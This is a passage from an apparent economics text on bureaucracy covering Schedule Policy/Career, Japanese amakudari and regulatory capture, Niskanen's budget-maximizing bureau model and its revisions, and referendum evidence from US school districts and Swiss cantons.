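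We also learn little about self-interest from these examples. OPM invokes Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets, but an air pollution inspector who defies the White House by enforcing the rules looks more like one of Gailmard and Patty's zealots. The president may still be right to object, since voters did not elect the inspector. But fear of dismissal would silence inspectors who warn that an order is illegal as easily as those who simply dislike it.

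#### The reply that it restores patronage

About 94 percent of the 40,500 comments on the proposed rule opposed it. Such comments are a poor measure of public opinion because unions and advocacy groups organize them. But many made the serious argument that employees who can be fired without appeal will learn to tell political appointees what they want to hear. Bednar warns of politicization on a scale the country has not seen since the nineteenth-century spoils system.

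OPM has a good historical defense of Schedule Policy/Career, which keeps merit hiring and forbids political loyalty tests. The Pendleton Act left employees removable at will, and its drafters thought merit hiring was enough to prevent patronage. The improvements in mail service that Aneja and Xu found came mostly in years when postal employees could not appeal a dismissal outside the post office. So even if their findings are evidence against patronage, they are not direct evidence against at-will employment.

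Two things weaken this answer. In 1883 Congress wrote the ban on political dismissals into law, with penalties for officials who broke it. The statute that now prohibits such practices doesn't cover employees in the new schedule, who have to rely on rules that their own agencies write and enforce. An agency head who wants to fire someone for political reasons would therefore also oversee the process for deciding whether the firing was political.

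The reformers' logic also depends on keeping politics out of hiring. The administration has asked applicants for many federal jobs to explain how they would advance the president's orders and priorities. Supporters can call this a test of willingness to do the job, while unions call it a loyalty question. In September 2026, AFSCME, a union of public employees, announced that it had won a preliminary ruling to keep the question off applications (AFSCME 2026). If the government eventually wins the case, political appointees could dismiss policy staff at will and see how much support for the president each potential replacement expresses.

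Xu, who co-wrote the postal study, told the American Economic Association that it seems "crazy" for a president to be unable to control people by hiring and firing them, but that politicians can abuse this discretion for private gain.

#### Where the law stands

The 1978 act exempts positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the usual protections. Before Schedule F, presidents had applied this exemption only to political appointees, and opponents say Congress meant it only for them. OPM replies that the terms can't refer to political appointees alone, because Congress used two of them elsewhere in the act to define the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers, at least 90 percent of whom must be career officials. Opponents find it odd that Congress would have given senior executives more protection than the people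 who work for them. OPM answers that agencies already have other powers over senior executives, such as reassigning them at will.

Opponents can also argue that tenure was a form of property for employees who already had it, so under the Constitution the government may not take it away without notice and a hearing. Bednar thinks this might persuade the lower courts but expects the Supreme Court to be harder to persuade. He suspects that the administration started with 8,000 mostly senior people to win a favorable first ruling and will add more later.

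When Trump signed the order in June 2026, two unions and two advocacy groups had lawsuits pending. Most of that litigation had been on hold until he named the positions, so his order allowed it to resume. The order gave agencies seven days to complete the transfers.

A separate set of cases could matter more. The administration has fired some employees outside the schedule on the theory that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, overrides their statutory protection. If the courts accept that theory, presidents will hardly need Schedule Policy/Career. In June the full federal appeals court that handles these disputes agreed to hear a challenge to such firings (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Jesse Furman, a district judge in New York, rejected the theory, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very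 equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Early in December another judge let a fired immigration judge's case go forward (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

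## Retirement jobs for Japan's elite officials

Japan's career officials earn regular salaries and seldom have to fear dismissal, but most have to leave their ministries before they are ready to stop working. Many then take jobs with companies or public bodies that their former ministry regulates or funds, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". It gives officials an interest that pays off only after they leave office, so an auditor who checked their bank accounts while they served might find nothing wrong.

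Japan began to examine candidates for higher office in the 1880s, partly following Prussia's example. Today's "career" officials are those who passed the hardest of several examinations. The two most prestigious ministries, the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), recruit heavily from the University of Tokyo.

### Why ministries find jobs for their retirees

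Officials who join a ministry in the same year form a cohort and rise at about the same pace for much of their careers. Near the top, each rank has fewer posts than the one below, and those passed over for promotion resign. By custom, the rest of the cohort has left by about the time one member becomes vice-minister, the highest post a career official can reach (Kato 2017, *Getting to the Root of Amakudari*). The cohort's members are then in their late fifties.

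Of 20 career officials who join a ministry together, at most one will become vice-minister. The others will have to leave, generally before they can draw a pension. Kato points out that they are hard to employ. Japanese companies have traditionally hired people young and kept them until retirement, and the ministries train generalists, who lack the technical skills an employer might pay for in mid-career. He argues that if officials had to find their own jobs, the best would leave in their twenties or thirties, when companies wanted them most.

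The ministry therefore finds jobs for its retiring officials. Incerti (2025), in *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door*, adds that it has to do this for nearly everyone because it cannot know at the start which recruits will rise. Recruits accept modest pay for decades on the understanding that the ministry will find them a job when they retire. By one estimate that Incerti cites, civil service salaries in 1989 were 11 percent below the average national wage, even though many officials had elite educations. The ministries largely did what recruits expected. Of 538 senior officials who retired in the year to August 2000, 485 had new jobs within three months.

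A ministry therefore needs a steady supply of jobs outside government, and the organizations most willing to provide them are often those that want something from the ministry.

### Former officials and public works contracts

In *Regulatory capture in public procurement* (2021), Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi tested whether companies got something in return for hiring retired officials. During the period they studied, officials needed approval from the National Personnel Authority, an independent government agency, to join a company closely connected with their former office within two years of leaving. According to Kindai University, the researchers matched the authority's published approvals for fiscal years 2001 to 2004 with the land ministry's records of bids for construction work. The ministry had a relatively large number of retirees in private companies, many of which depended on it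 for contracts.

Big contractors might both hire more officials and win more contracts because of their size. To account for this, Asai and colleagues followed each company over time and compared its success with and without a new hire from the ministry. In a 2017 version of the study, hiring an official raised a company's chance of winning a contract by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. That is an increase of 6.6 to 10.8 percent, which implies a starting chance of about 11 percent. A company that bid 100 times would win roughly one extra contract, which could be worth more than the retiree's salary.

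Asai and colleagues concluded that companies were giving retired officials jobs in exchange for contracts, and that the ministry as an organization was substantially involved, rather than just individual officials making private deals. This makes sense because a retired official no longer awards contracts. The officials who do are still in office, and they will want the company to hire retirees when they retire themselves.

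A bid-rigging case from 2007 shows how such help can work. According to UNAFEI, a United Nations crime-prevention institute in Tokyo, land ministry officials told a go-between which company they wanted to win contracts for water gates, so that the bidders could arrange the result. The ministry later demanded about 800 million yen in damages jointly from the companies, two former staff members and three of its own retirees.

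Officials may have other reasons to steer contracts, though. *Collusion between public procurers and suppliers in the context of Japan's public procurement* (2016) argues that they sometimes help to rig bids because they fear a failed project. A buyer often can't judge the quality of construction work until it is finished, so an official may prefer a company he trusts to the lowest bidder. A company with a former official on its staff might be easier to trust. Comparing the same company before and after it hires a former official does not rule this out, because officials could start to trust the company when it hires him.

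### The 2007 law and the education ministry

In 2007 the Diet, Japan's parliament, replaced the approval system with three bans, which took effect at the end of 2008. Serving officials may not arrange outside jobs for colleagues or former colleagues. They also may not seek jobs for themselves with organizations that have a stake in their work. For two years after leaving, they may not lobby their old office. A leaflet for employers gives examples of forbidden requests, such as a retiree asking former colleagues to reduce a penalty on his new company or to give him bidding information before it is published.

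The law created the independent Reemployment Surveillance Committee (再就職等監視委員会) to enforce the bans, but the committee did not meet until March 2012.

The best-known violation came to light in January 2017. Waseda University, a leading private university in Tokyo, had hired a senior education ministry official almost as soon as he left. The government's inquiry found a systematic scheme in which retired officials acted as intermediaries, because the law banned only serving officials from arranging jobs. But serving officials were also involved, and some apparently conspired to mislead the committee. By Kato's count, 43 officials had faced discipline by the spring.

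Kato expected the punishments to change little. He argued that both sides still wanted the arrangement, so they would find a way around each new rule. Universities were short of students and hoped for the ministry's favor. Since the 1990s the ministry had been pressing them to compete in teaching and research, and over the same period the universities had given more faculty posts to former officials. An opposition bill to extend the ban to retired officials did not become law.

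The committee now looks into every new job that former managers report, about 1,800 in fiscal 2025. It confirmed two cases of violations that year, for a total of 31 since 2012. In one, a Patent Office manager had asked an organization with a stake in his work for a job, and two more senior officials had each passed on information about him to help him get it. In the other, a health ministry section chief had looked for a job with an organization that had a stake in the chief's work.

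Thirty-one cases in 14 years could mean that officials mostly obey the law or that they seldom get caught. Ministries normally investigate their own staff, although the committee supervises and can take over. The committee's minutes from February 2025 describe personnel staff giving companies information about retiring officials before the government published it, and other officials passing such information to former colleagues who worked at companies. This is illegal only if the official meant to get someone a job, which is hard to prove. The committee has been stricter about carelessness. In July 2026 a member argued that officials who look for a job without properly checking for a conflict of interest have still broken the law.

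The government has also tried to reduce the need for placement. A public job-matching center, which the law exempts from the ban, has run an online service for retiring officials since 2019. Since 2023 the government has been raising the retirement age in steps from 60, and it will reach 65 in 2031. Kato had recommended letting officials keep their rank and salary until about 65, but under the reform managers generally have to step down from management at 60, and their pay then falls by about 30 percent. A bureau chief who minds the loss of status may still prefer to join a company's board.

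### Who gets which job, and what the employers gain

The 2007 law also requires officials to report the jobs they take, and Incerti used these reports to study more than 12,000 first jobs after retirement between 2009 and 2019. The study therefore covers amakudari only after the bans. Its results broadly agree with those of Asai and colleagues, though it measures different benefits.

Incerti found separate job markets for senior and lower-ranking officials. Just over half of vice-ministers and assistant vice-ministers joined publicly listed companies. Only 31 percent of the officials below them did so, while nearly half went to nonprofit "public interest corporations", many of which depend largely on government money.

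Incerti measured what companies gained by comparing those that hired a former official with similar companies that had not. Companies that hired one held about 3 billion yen more in government loans two to three years later, but the difference had disappeared by the fifth year. Hires from the finance ministry and METI accounted for the increase, and hires from other ministries had no apparent effect. The result is somewhat fragile. When Incerti required the companies to resemble each other for two years before the hire instead of one, the overall estimate was no longer statistically significant, and the estimate for the two elite ministries remained significant only in the year of the hire. The companies that hired officials had also, if anything, been growing faster beforehand, and a growing company tends to borrow more anyway.

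Investors seemed to value some of these hires. When Japan's main business newspaper reported that a company had hired a very senior official as an adviser, manager or executive, the company's share price rose by about 2.2 percent more than overall market movements would predict. News that an official had joined a company's board made almost no difference. This comparison rests on only 25 hires as advisers, managers or executives and 19 board appointments.

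The nonprofit jobs matter more to the case for capture, because the ministry itself may be paying for them. The Japan Construction Information Center hired 21 land ministry officials over the period and received government contracts worth about 1.15 billion yen, including 1.07 billion from the land ministry. Across some 25,000 contracts and subsidies, Incerti found that nonprofits received negotiated contracts, meaning those awarded without competitive bidding, worth about 50 million yen more when they had a former official as a director.

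Incerti found no such effect for officials who joined a nonprofit straight from the ministry, and suggests that officials are waiting out a two-year ban on joining organizations they used to oversee. The committee's list of restrictions does not include such a ban. The limit on lobbying could explain the delay equally well, since a new director who cannot approach his old office can do little to help negotiate with it.

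Incerti also checked the contract values against Benford's law, a pattern in which many naturally occurring figures begin with 1 and few begin with 9. Auditors treat departures from it as a possible sign of invented or fixed numbers. Negotiated contracts with nonprofits that employed former officials did not fit the pattern, while contracts awarded by competitive bidding fit it closely. The mismatch is a reason to examine the negotiated contracts further, but it is weak evidence of price fixing, partly because a smaller set of contracts will stray further from the pattern by chance.

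### The case for amakudari

Defenders say the practice spreads expertise. A company that has to follow complicated safety rules can benefit from hiring someone who helped write them. Kato accepts that some retirees' skills suit their new employers. He opposes a total ban because it would stop useful movement between government and business, and because a good hire is hard to distinguish in law from one a ministry has forced on an employer. According to the committee's minutes from August 2025, staff cuts have made experienced people scarce in some fields of administration, so companies may recruit them more actively.

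Expertise probably explains only a minority of the jobs. The officials and executives Incerti interviewed mostly said that former officials were valuable for their connections, not for technical or managerial skill. Private loans to companies also did not rise after they hired a former official, although banks should have been readier to lend if the hire had made the company better run. Kato also cites research finding that the industries that employed the most retired officials later grew the least. The retirees may not have caused the decline, since declining industries may have more reason to seek the government's help.

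The other defense is that a deferred reward can keep officials honest while they serve, much as the hope of a higher degree seems to have restrained some of the Chinese gentry. Gary Becker and George Stigler made a similar argument in 1974 for giving law enforcers pensions that they would lose if caught taking bribes. Suppose a retirement job is worth R more to an official than anything he could find for himself, and he has a chance q of losing it if he takes a bribe B. Leaving other penalties aside, the bribe is a bad bargain whenever

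qR > B.

If an official's retirement job is worth 60 million yen and taking a bribe carries a one-in-five chance of losing it, he should refuse any bribe below 12 million yen.

But this only works if the ministry withholds the job from officials who misbehave. Incerti's account of recruitment implies that almost every official gets some job, which weakens the threat, although a ministry can still give a disappointing official a worse one. The reward also has to depend on the right conduct, and a ministry may instead reward loyalty to itself, including silence about its mistakes. And if an inspector hopes to work for a company he inspects, he needs its goodwill to get the job, so the same reward encourages him to be lenient.

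Officials might also impress future employers by being strict. Incerti notes that research from other countries supports both favoritism and strictness. Several studies found that regulators favored the industries they might join, while a 2015 study of the US Securities and Exchange Commission by DeHaan and colleagues found evidence that regulators enforced the rules more firmly to show their ability.

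### Evidence that would separate capture from expertise

Amakudari meets much of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, with officials in place of the industry. The pattern has repeated for decades, and education ministry officials worked to preserve it after the Diet tried to stop it. It is harder to establish whether it harms the public.

Prices and quality would be the most useful evidence of whether companies hire retired officials for their expertise or to buy favors. Expertise should help companies build better or more cheaply, while favors should lead the government to pay more for the same work. The answer may differ from place to place. Incerti cites a study of Brazil in which medical suppliers that hired former officials charged the government lower prices.

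Researchers could also check whether companies that hire former officials win more contracts from other customers. A retiree's engineering knowledge should help a company win work from city governments and private clients as well as from the retiree's old ministry, while connections should help much less outside that ministry. To test whether deferred rewards keep officials honest, researchers could compare officials' records in office with the jobs they later got. If the rewards work, officials who enforced the rules fairly against powerful companies should have got jobs at least as good as those of officials who went easy on them.

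The higher retirement age may provide another test of why ministries give contracts to nonprofits. As officials stay longer, ministries should need fewer outside posts for them. The contracts should then shrink if ministries give them partly to support jobs for retirees, but continue much as before if ministries give them because they need the work done.

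## Niskanen's model of the budget-maximizing bureau

Chinese magistrates wanted silver, American postal workers wanted secure jobs, and Japanese ministries wanted posts for their retirees. The American economist William Niskanen thought that the pursuit of a larger budget could stand in for nearly everything officials want. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget, and worked out what the public would receive as a result.

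Economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures. Niskanen had worked as a policy analyst in and around the Defense Department. His former student Weimer (2013) writes in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* that seeing bureaucracy's faults in those years helped prompt the book.

### The assumptions

The basic model has five assumptions:

1. Only one bureau supplies the service.
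2. Only one sponsor, usually a legislature, pays for it.
3. The bureau knows what the service costs and what the sponsor would pay for it. The sponsor doesn't know the cost.
4. The bureau offers a total amount of service for a total budget, and the sponsor must take the whole offer or get nothing.
5. The bureau's chief wants the largest budget that will still cover the cost of what the bureau has promised.

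*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) supports the fifth assumption by listing what a chief might care about: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the bureau is to run or to change. Niskanen thought all of these grow with the budget. He also thought the assumption would roughly fit public-spirited chiefs, since the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased their bureaus' budgets. A health official who wants to vaccinate more children also needs more money, so the model can apply to officials who aren't greedy. According to Weimer, Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's work, and called himself a zealot for efficiency.

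The fourth assumption, the all-or-nothing offer, matters most for the result. Someone buying milk can stop when the next carton isn't worth its price, but a sponsor facing such an offer must take or refuse the whole package. It will therefore accept any package worth even slightly more than its price.

### Why the bureau produces too much

Let Q be the amount of service. Its total value to the sponsor is

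aQ − bQ²,

where the second term makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The least it could cost is

cQ + dQ²,

so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The letters a, b, c and d are positive numbers that differ from service to service, and a is larger than c.

An extra unit is worth a − 2bQ and costs c + 2dQ. The best output is where these are equal, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth:

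Q = (a − c)/(2(b + d)).

The chief instead wants the largest budget. The sponsor will pay up to the full value of the package, so the budget can be as high as aQ − bQ², which keeps growing until Q reaches a/(2b). But the budget also has to cover the cost:

aQ − bQ² ≥ cQ + dQ², which means Q ≤ (a − c)/(b + d).

This limit is exactly twice the best output. The bureau produces that much unless the budget stops growing first, at a/(2b).

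Suppose a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 0.5. The best output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,000, leaving the public a surplus of 600. The bureau proposes 40 units for a budget of 2,400. They are worth 2,400 to the sponsor and cost 2,400 to produce, so the surplus is zero. The last unit costs about 80 and is worth about 20.

The legislature would be better off with 20 units for 1,000, but it doesn't know it could get them at that price. As Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau exaggerates the cost of any smaller output. The chief can say that 20 units would cost nearly 1,600, and the legislature has no figures of its own to check this against.

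The bureau spends all 2,400 on producing the service as cheaply as possible, and Niskanen pointed out that an efficiency study would find no wasted resources. The harm comes from the 20 extra units, which cost 600 more than they are worth. A bureau full of able, hard-working people could therefore still produce no net benefit.

### What happens when costs fall

If c falls to 10 and the other numbers stay the same, the bureau could cover its costs up to 60 units, but its budget stops growing at 50 because the sponsor has no use for more. The bureau therefore supplies 50 units for a budget of 2,500. Those units could have cost as little as 1,750, so the other 750 is slack, which Niskanen called "fat". The best output would have been 30 units, with a surplus of 1,350.

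A chief who wants a larger budget has a reason to look for savings only while c is above 25. As c falls from 40 to 25, output rises from 40 units to 50 and the budget from 2,400 to 2,500. Below 25, further savings increase neither. Niskanen used this to explain why bureaus seemed both to work at cutting costs and to waste huge sums. He expected new bureaus to be careful with money, and older ones, or those facing a rapid rise in demand, to be careless.

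### Officials who prefer slack to size

In 1974 Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed a different aim. In their model, officials also value slack, or the "discretionary budget".

If slack is all they want, they maximize

(aQ − bQ²) − (cQ + dQ²).

This equals the public's surplus, so it is largest at the best output. With c at 40, the bureau goes back to supplying 20 units but still charges 1,600 for them. The officials absorb the surplus of 600, so the public gets the right amount of service but no net benefit.

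Niskanen came to accept this revision because of a problem in his own model that the economist Earl Thompson had pointed out in a review. The model implied that a bureau was perfectly efficient as long as its sponsor valued another unit of output at all, and wasteful only when the sponsor wanted no more. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) conceded that this did not fit most people's view of how bureaus behave, including his own. Weimer remembers that the problem troubled Niskanen in the evening seminars he held for his students. Niskanen also apologized to Migué and Bélanger for failing to see the importance of their paper when he first replied to it.

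Niskanen's revised model assumes that officials value their income and the comforts of office. Both may depend on the bureau's output and on its slack, the part of its budget beyond what the output needs. A company's managers can often take a share of its profit, but civil service rules forbid officials to take slack home, so they spend it on comforts at work. Weimer notes that they also have to hide it, because a sponsor that discovers the true cost may cut the next budget. Some Qing officials resisted larger legal allowances for a similar reason.

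If β is the weight an official puts on output and γ the weight on slack, the bureau produces

Q = [(β + γ)/(β + 2γ)] × (a − c)/(b + d).

The bureau produces the best output when β is zero and twice that amount when γ is zero, as in the original model. If output counts twice as much as slack, the bureau with c = 40 produces 30 units. Its officials absorb 450 of the possible surplus of 600, and overproduction wastes the other 150.

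This is more believable than either extreme but harder to test, because any output from 20 to 40 fits some pair of weights, and nobody can observe the weights directly.

### Sponsors that pay by the unit

The sponsor gains nothing in any of these versions, because it always pays the full value of what it receives. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that this amounts to charging the sponsor the most it would pay for each unit, a power that few private monopolies have. Thompson had suggested that the sponsor could defend itself by insisting on a flat price per unit, equal to what the last unit is worth. If the bureau offers 40 units for 2,400 and the fortieth is worth about 20, the sponsor would pay only about 800. The bureau couldn't cover its costs with that and would have to offer fewer units.

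In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) worked out what happens in two cases where a legislative committee pays a flat price.

In one version, the committee reveals how many units it would buy at each price, and the bureau then reports whatever price brings in the most money. With c at 40, the bureau asks for 52 a unit and the committee buys 24 units, which is still slightly more than the best output.

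In the other, the committee keeps its demand secret and makes the bureau first say how much it would supply at each price. A chief who wants a large budget should promise the most the bureau can supply at each price without a loss. At a price of 50 that is 20 units, and at 60 it is 40. These answers reveal the bureau's true average costs, so the committee can choose the best output, 20 units, and pay only what it costs.

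Miller and Moe note that officials who want slack would behave like a private contractor seeking profit. Their formulas give these results when c is 40:

| How the sponsor buys | Officials want a large budget | Officials want slack |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects a whole package | 40 units, no slack, sponsor gains 0 | 20 units, 600 slack, sponsor gains 0 |
| Pays by the unit and reveals its demand | 24 units, no slack, sponsor gains 576 | 12 units, 360 slack, sponsor gains 144 |
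| Pays by the unit and hides its demand | 20 units, no slack, sponsor gains 600 | 15 units, 112.5 slack, sponsor gains 450 |

The sponsor does better in both columns when it pays by the unit, and better still when it also hides its demand. But under either arrangement, bureaus that want slack produce too little. A bureau that knows the demand restricts output to keep the price high, as any monopolist would. When the sponsor hides its demand, output is too low because the sponsor buys less to keep the price down.

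Niskanen had suggested contracting out services to private companies. The right-hand column also applies to a private company with no competitors, so contracting out could leave the public with too little of the service. Miller and Moe conclude that a bureau usually serves the public better than a contractor without competitors if the committee's wishes are typical of the legislature's.

A legislature can't keep its demand secret forever, since each year's budget reveals something about what it values. But its members and their priorities change, and it decides what information the bureau has to provide. Miller and Moe also criticize budget reforms that require legislators to set out their goals in detail, because this shows bureaus how much they can charge.

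Paying by the unit also requires output that can be counted in units. Congress could compare military aircraft by price, as it did with the Harrier at $4.6 million each, but a unit of diplomacy is hard to define.

### Monitoring and rival bureaus

The sponsor can also reduce the bureau's information advantage by inspecting the bureau, setting up a second one to compare costs, or buying information from junior staff. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe proposed in 1975 that it would do so as long as the savings covered the cost.

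Suppose officials are absorbing the whole surplus of 600, and successive audits would recover 240, 180, 120 and 60 of it. If each audit costs 100, the sponsor should stop after three, because the fourth would cost more than it recovers. The three audits recover 540 at a cost of 300 and leave 60 with the officials, so the total loss falls from 600 to 360. A sensible sponsor will therefore knowingly tolerate some slack. Breton and Wintrobe thought that overproduction would be cheaper to control than waste, so most of the remaining loss would be waste.

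Niskanen accepted this as a starting point but doubted that legislators would do even the monitoring that was worthwhile. An average congressional district pays about 1/435 of federal taxes, so it receives only about 1/435 of any saving from oversight, and its representative could spend the same hours helping constituents. In his simple model of a legislator seeking votes, avoidable costs were about 21 times as high as they would be if the representative's district received the whole saving. He thought the real loss would be smaller, because party leaders can reward members who do oversight.

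A rival supplier weakens the bureau's monopoly. If the sponsor can buy the same service elsewhere at a fixed price of p per unit, then in Niskanen's revised model slack can be at most

(p − c)/(p + c)

as a share of the bureau's least possible cost. With c at 40 and a rival charging 50, the limit is about 11 percent. Without the rival, officials who wanted only slack could keep 60 percent.

Niskanen recommended competition between bureaus from the start, and complained that reformers kept merging bureaus that did similar work. Miller and Moe agree that competition helps if the committee in charge is typical of the legislature. But the cost formula leaves out fixed costs, such as the expense of a second headquarters.

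### Whether the sponsor wants a smaller budget

All these defenses assume that the people overseeing the bureau want to restrain it, but Niskanen thought they often don't. American legislators tend to seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, so members from farming areas oversee the agriculture department. Such a committee wants more of the service than the legislature as a whole does, and other members rarely change its decisions. Niskanen still expected the committee to object to waste, because waste would mean less service for the same money.

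Miller and Moe reply that in this case the committee makes the all-or-nothing offer, because it sends the budget to the full legislature for a vote. They divide the legislature into three equal groups by how much they want the service. The keenest group runs the committee but needs the middle group's votes to pass a budget. If the committee is keen enough and the middle group is typical of the whole legislature, output returns to 40 units, even if the committee pays by the unit and hides its demand. Competition between bureaus makes no difference, because the committee wants the extra output. Miller and Moe therefore blame the legislature more than the bureau. They also doubt that such committees are the norm, since studies of Congress had found its appropriations committees frugal.

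Their model can also produce too little output. Suppose the service benefits mainly the committee's own districts, so the middle group would pay at most 60 a unit for even a small amount, compared with 100 for the legislature as a whole. With c at 40, the middle group will approve only about 13 units, fewer than the best output of 20. The bureau and the committee both want more, and the public would benefit if they got it.

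Conybeare raises a related problem with the best output, which Niskanen calculated from the sponsor's own valuation. When a town pays for schools or a park, people in neighboring towns benefit without contributing, and the town has no reason to count their benefit. If each unit is worth an extra 60 to the neighbors and c is 40, the best output for everyone is 40 units, which is what the budget-maximizing bureau supplies.

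## What tests of the budget-maximizing model found

Niskanen's original model claims that officials want the largest possible budget, and that they can get it by making an all-or-nothing offer to a sponsor that doesn't know what the service costs. The best evidence for the second claim comes from American school districts, where voters take the sponsor's place and vote on the offer in a referendum.

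### School budgets in Oregon

In the early 1970s, school officials in Oregon drew up a local budget each year, and voters could only approve or reject it. Officials could hold another vote after a defeat, but if no budget passed, the district was limited to a fallback amount set by rules in the state constitution. In many districts that amount was too low to run the schools, and some districts' schools closed for several months after voters rejected the budget.

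Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who study the economics of politics, showed why a low fallback helps officials who want to spend. Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 100, and the voter judges any other budget only by how far it is from 100. If rejection means a budget of 60, the voter will accept anything up to 140, because 140 is no further from the ideal than 60 is. As long as the fallback is below the ideal, the most the voter will accept is

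2 × ideal − fallback.

With a fallback of 90, the limit drops to 110. With a fallback of 120, the voter will reject any increase, so officials who want to spend should take the 120 without holding a vote. The median voter decides the outcome, since half the voters want more than that person and half want less. Officials who wanted what the median voter wanted would propose 100 whether the fallback was 60 or 90.

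Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested whether the threat of closing schools led to larger budget proposals in 111 Oregon districts in the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district could threaten closure if its fallback, the amount it could spend without voter approval, was below about $211 per student. Districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3 percent larger than districts just above it. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, report a similar gap of about 15 percent from other work on Oregon. In that work, districts that held no referendum spent more than 99 percent of their fallback, as expected if officials wanted to spend.

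Officials also benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid. The average first proposal was $957 per student, of which $229 came from the state. Voters behaved as if this aid did not exist, so districts spent it on top of what voters had approved instead of using it to lower local taxes. In the example, suppose the district will receive 30 in aid regardless of the vote, and the voter thinks the fallback is 60. A voter who knew about the aid would count the fallback as 90 and accept at most 110 in total. A voter who didn't know would approve 140, and the district would spend 170. In Oregon the average aid alone was above the $211 line, so few districts could have threatened closure if voters had taken it into account. However, Ladha and colleagues inferred this ignorance from spending patterns rather than by asking voters.

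The simple formula does not fit all the results. It implies that officials propose less where the fallback is higher, but among districts above the $211 line, proposals were nearly 2 percent higher where the fallback was 10 percent higher. Romer and Rosenthal's fuller theory, in which officials are unsure who will vote, allows for either result, which makes it harder to refute.

Officials did not react much to losing, either. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 put the same budget to the voters again and three asked for slightly more. All 42 passed a budget within four attempts. Ladha and colleagues suggest that supporters become more likely to vote as closure approaches. They cite a Michigan district where a defeated budget passed unchanged after more women with school-age children turned out.

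A later change in Oregon's rules provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990, each district's fallback was at least equal to its previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared this period with the years before it, when the fallback was often zero or very low. The new "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, though officials presumably wanted money as much as before.

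### Referendums in other places

If officials propose the largest budget voters will accept, about half the voters should vote yes, because a comfortable win means the officials could have asked for more. Romer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. A school board that lost the vote could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open but might cut activities such as sports. Their model predicted 65 percent support for the first proposal in a district with 500 students and 50 percent in a district with about 6,900.

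This could mean that large districts had more ambitious officials, but their voters probably also disagreed more about how much to spend, which would reduce support for any proposal. Romer and colleagues concluded that this disagreement explained most of the effect of size on the vote. The boards also had limited room to ask for more, since a request 11 percent above an average district's was enough to turn a likely narrow win into a likely narrow defeat.

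More recent evidence comes from California. Until 2000, a school district that wanted to borrow for buildings needed approval from two-thirds of voters. Proposition 39 lowered this to 55 percent. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (Grosz and Milton, 2022) uses more than 4,000 local elections to compare school and community college districts with local governments whose threshold had not changed. The districts' proposals grew by 59 percent, and voter-approved borrowing more than doubled. The median yes vote fell from about 70 to 64 percent, while the required share fell by almost 12 points. Districts therefore used some of their new freedom to ask for more and kept the rest as a safety margin.

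Larger proposals don't show that districts borrowed too much, because under the old rule just over a third of voters could block a school that everyone else wanted. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) simulated what would have happened without Proposition 39. In the simulation, student achievement grew 19 percent less than it actually did, while house prices grew about as much as they actually did. If the extra borrowing had mostly been wasted, buyers should have paid less for houses that came with higher taxes. But these results depend heavily on the model. In comments on the study, Milyo (2025) pointed out that few states have suitable data from before 2000 and that voting rules rarely change within a state.

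Referendums seem to have restrained spending in Switzerland. In *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, Feld and Matsusaka studied Swiss cantons (the equivalent of states) from 1980 to 1998. Where new programs required a referendum, spending was 19 percent lower in the median canton, after allowing for other differences. This suggests that Swiss governments wanted to spend more than voters did. Swiss voters can reject a new program without losing existing services, unlike Oregon voters, who risked losing their schools if they rejected a budget.

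### Whether officials profit from growth

None of these studies shows why school officials wanted to spend. Niskanen had listed salary first among the things that grow with a bureau's budget. In *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), Johnson and Libecap describe a large literature that makes a similar assumption about ordinary government employees, that they vote for candidates who would expand the government because they expect growth to raise their pay.

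In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) studied a random sample of federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Civil service rules largely insulated employees from changes in their agency's staffing and budget. The political scientist Robert Young (1991) also found only a weak link between growing budgets and officials' careers.

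The salary grades that Congress set up in 1923 help explain this. A clerk in a shrinking agency earns about as much as a clerk doing the same work in a growing one, so the rules that protected officials also removed one of their reasons to seek larger budgets.

These results are weaker evidence about bureau heads, the people Niskanen's assumption was about. A random sample of employees includes few of them, and they might want a larger budget for the reputation and power it brings. They may also expect a better-paid job outside government after running a large agency, and federal salary records would not show that pay.

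Friedman objects that a large budget may be worth very little to the person in charge of it. He imagines an official, Abe, who has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms. This leaves $100,000 for Abe's pay, a secretary and the office rent. Another official, Bernie, has only $1 million but doesn't have to do anything with it. Most people would rather be Bernie, so Friedman argues that officials should want the surplus left after they have done the required work. Migué and Bélanger had already proposed much the same change to the model. But the example leaves out prestige, and some people might prefer Abe's job if it put them in charge of an important program.

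### What senior officials say they want

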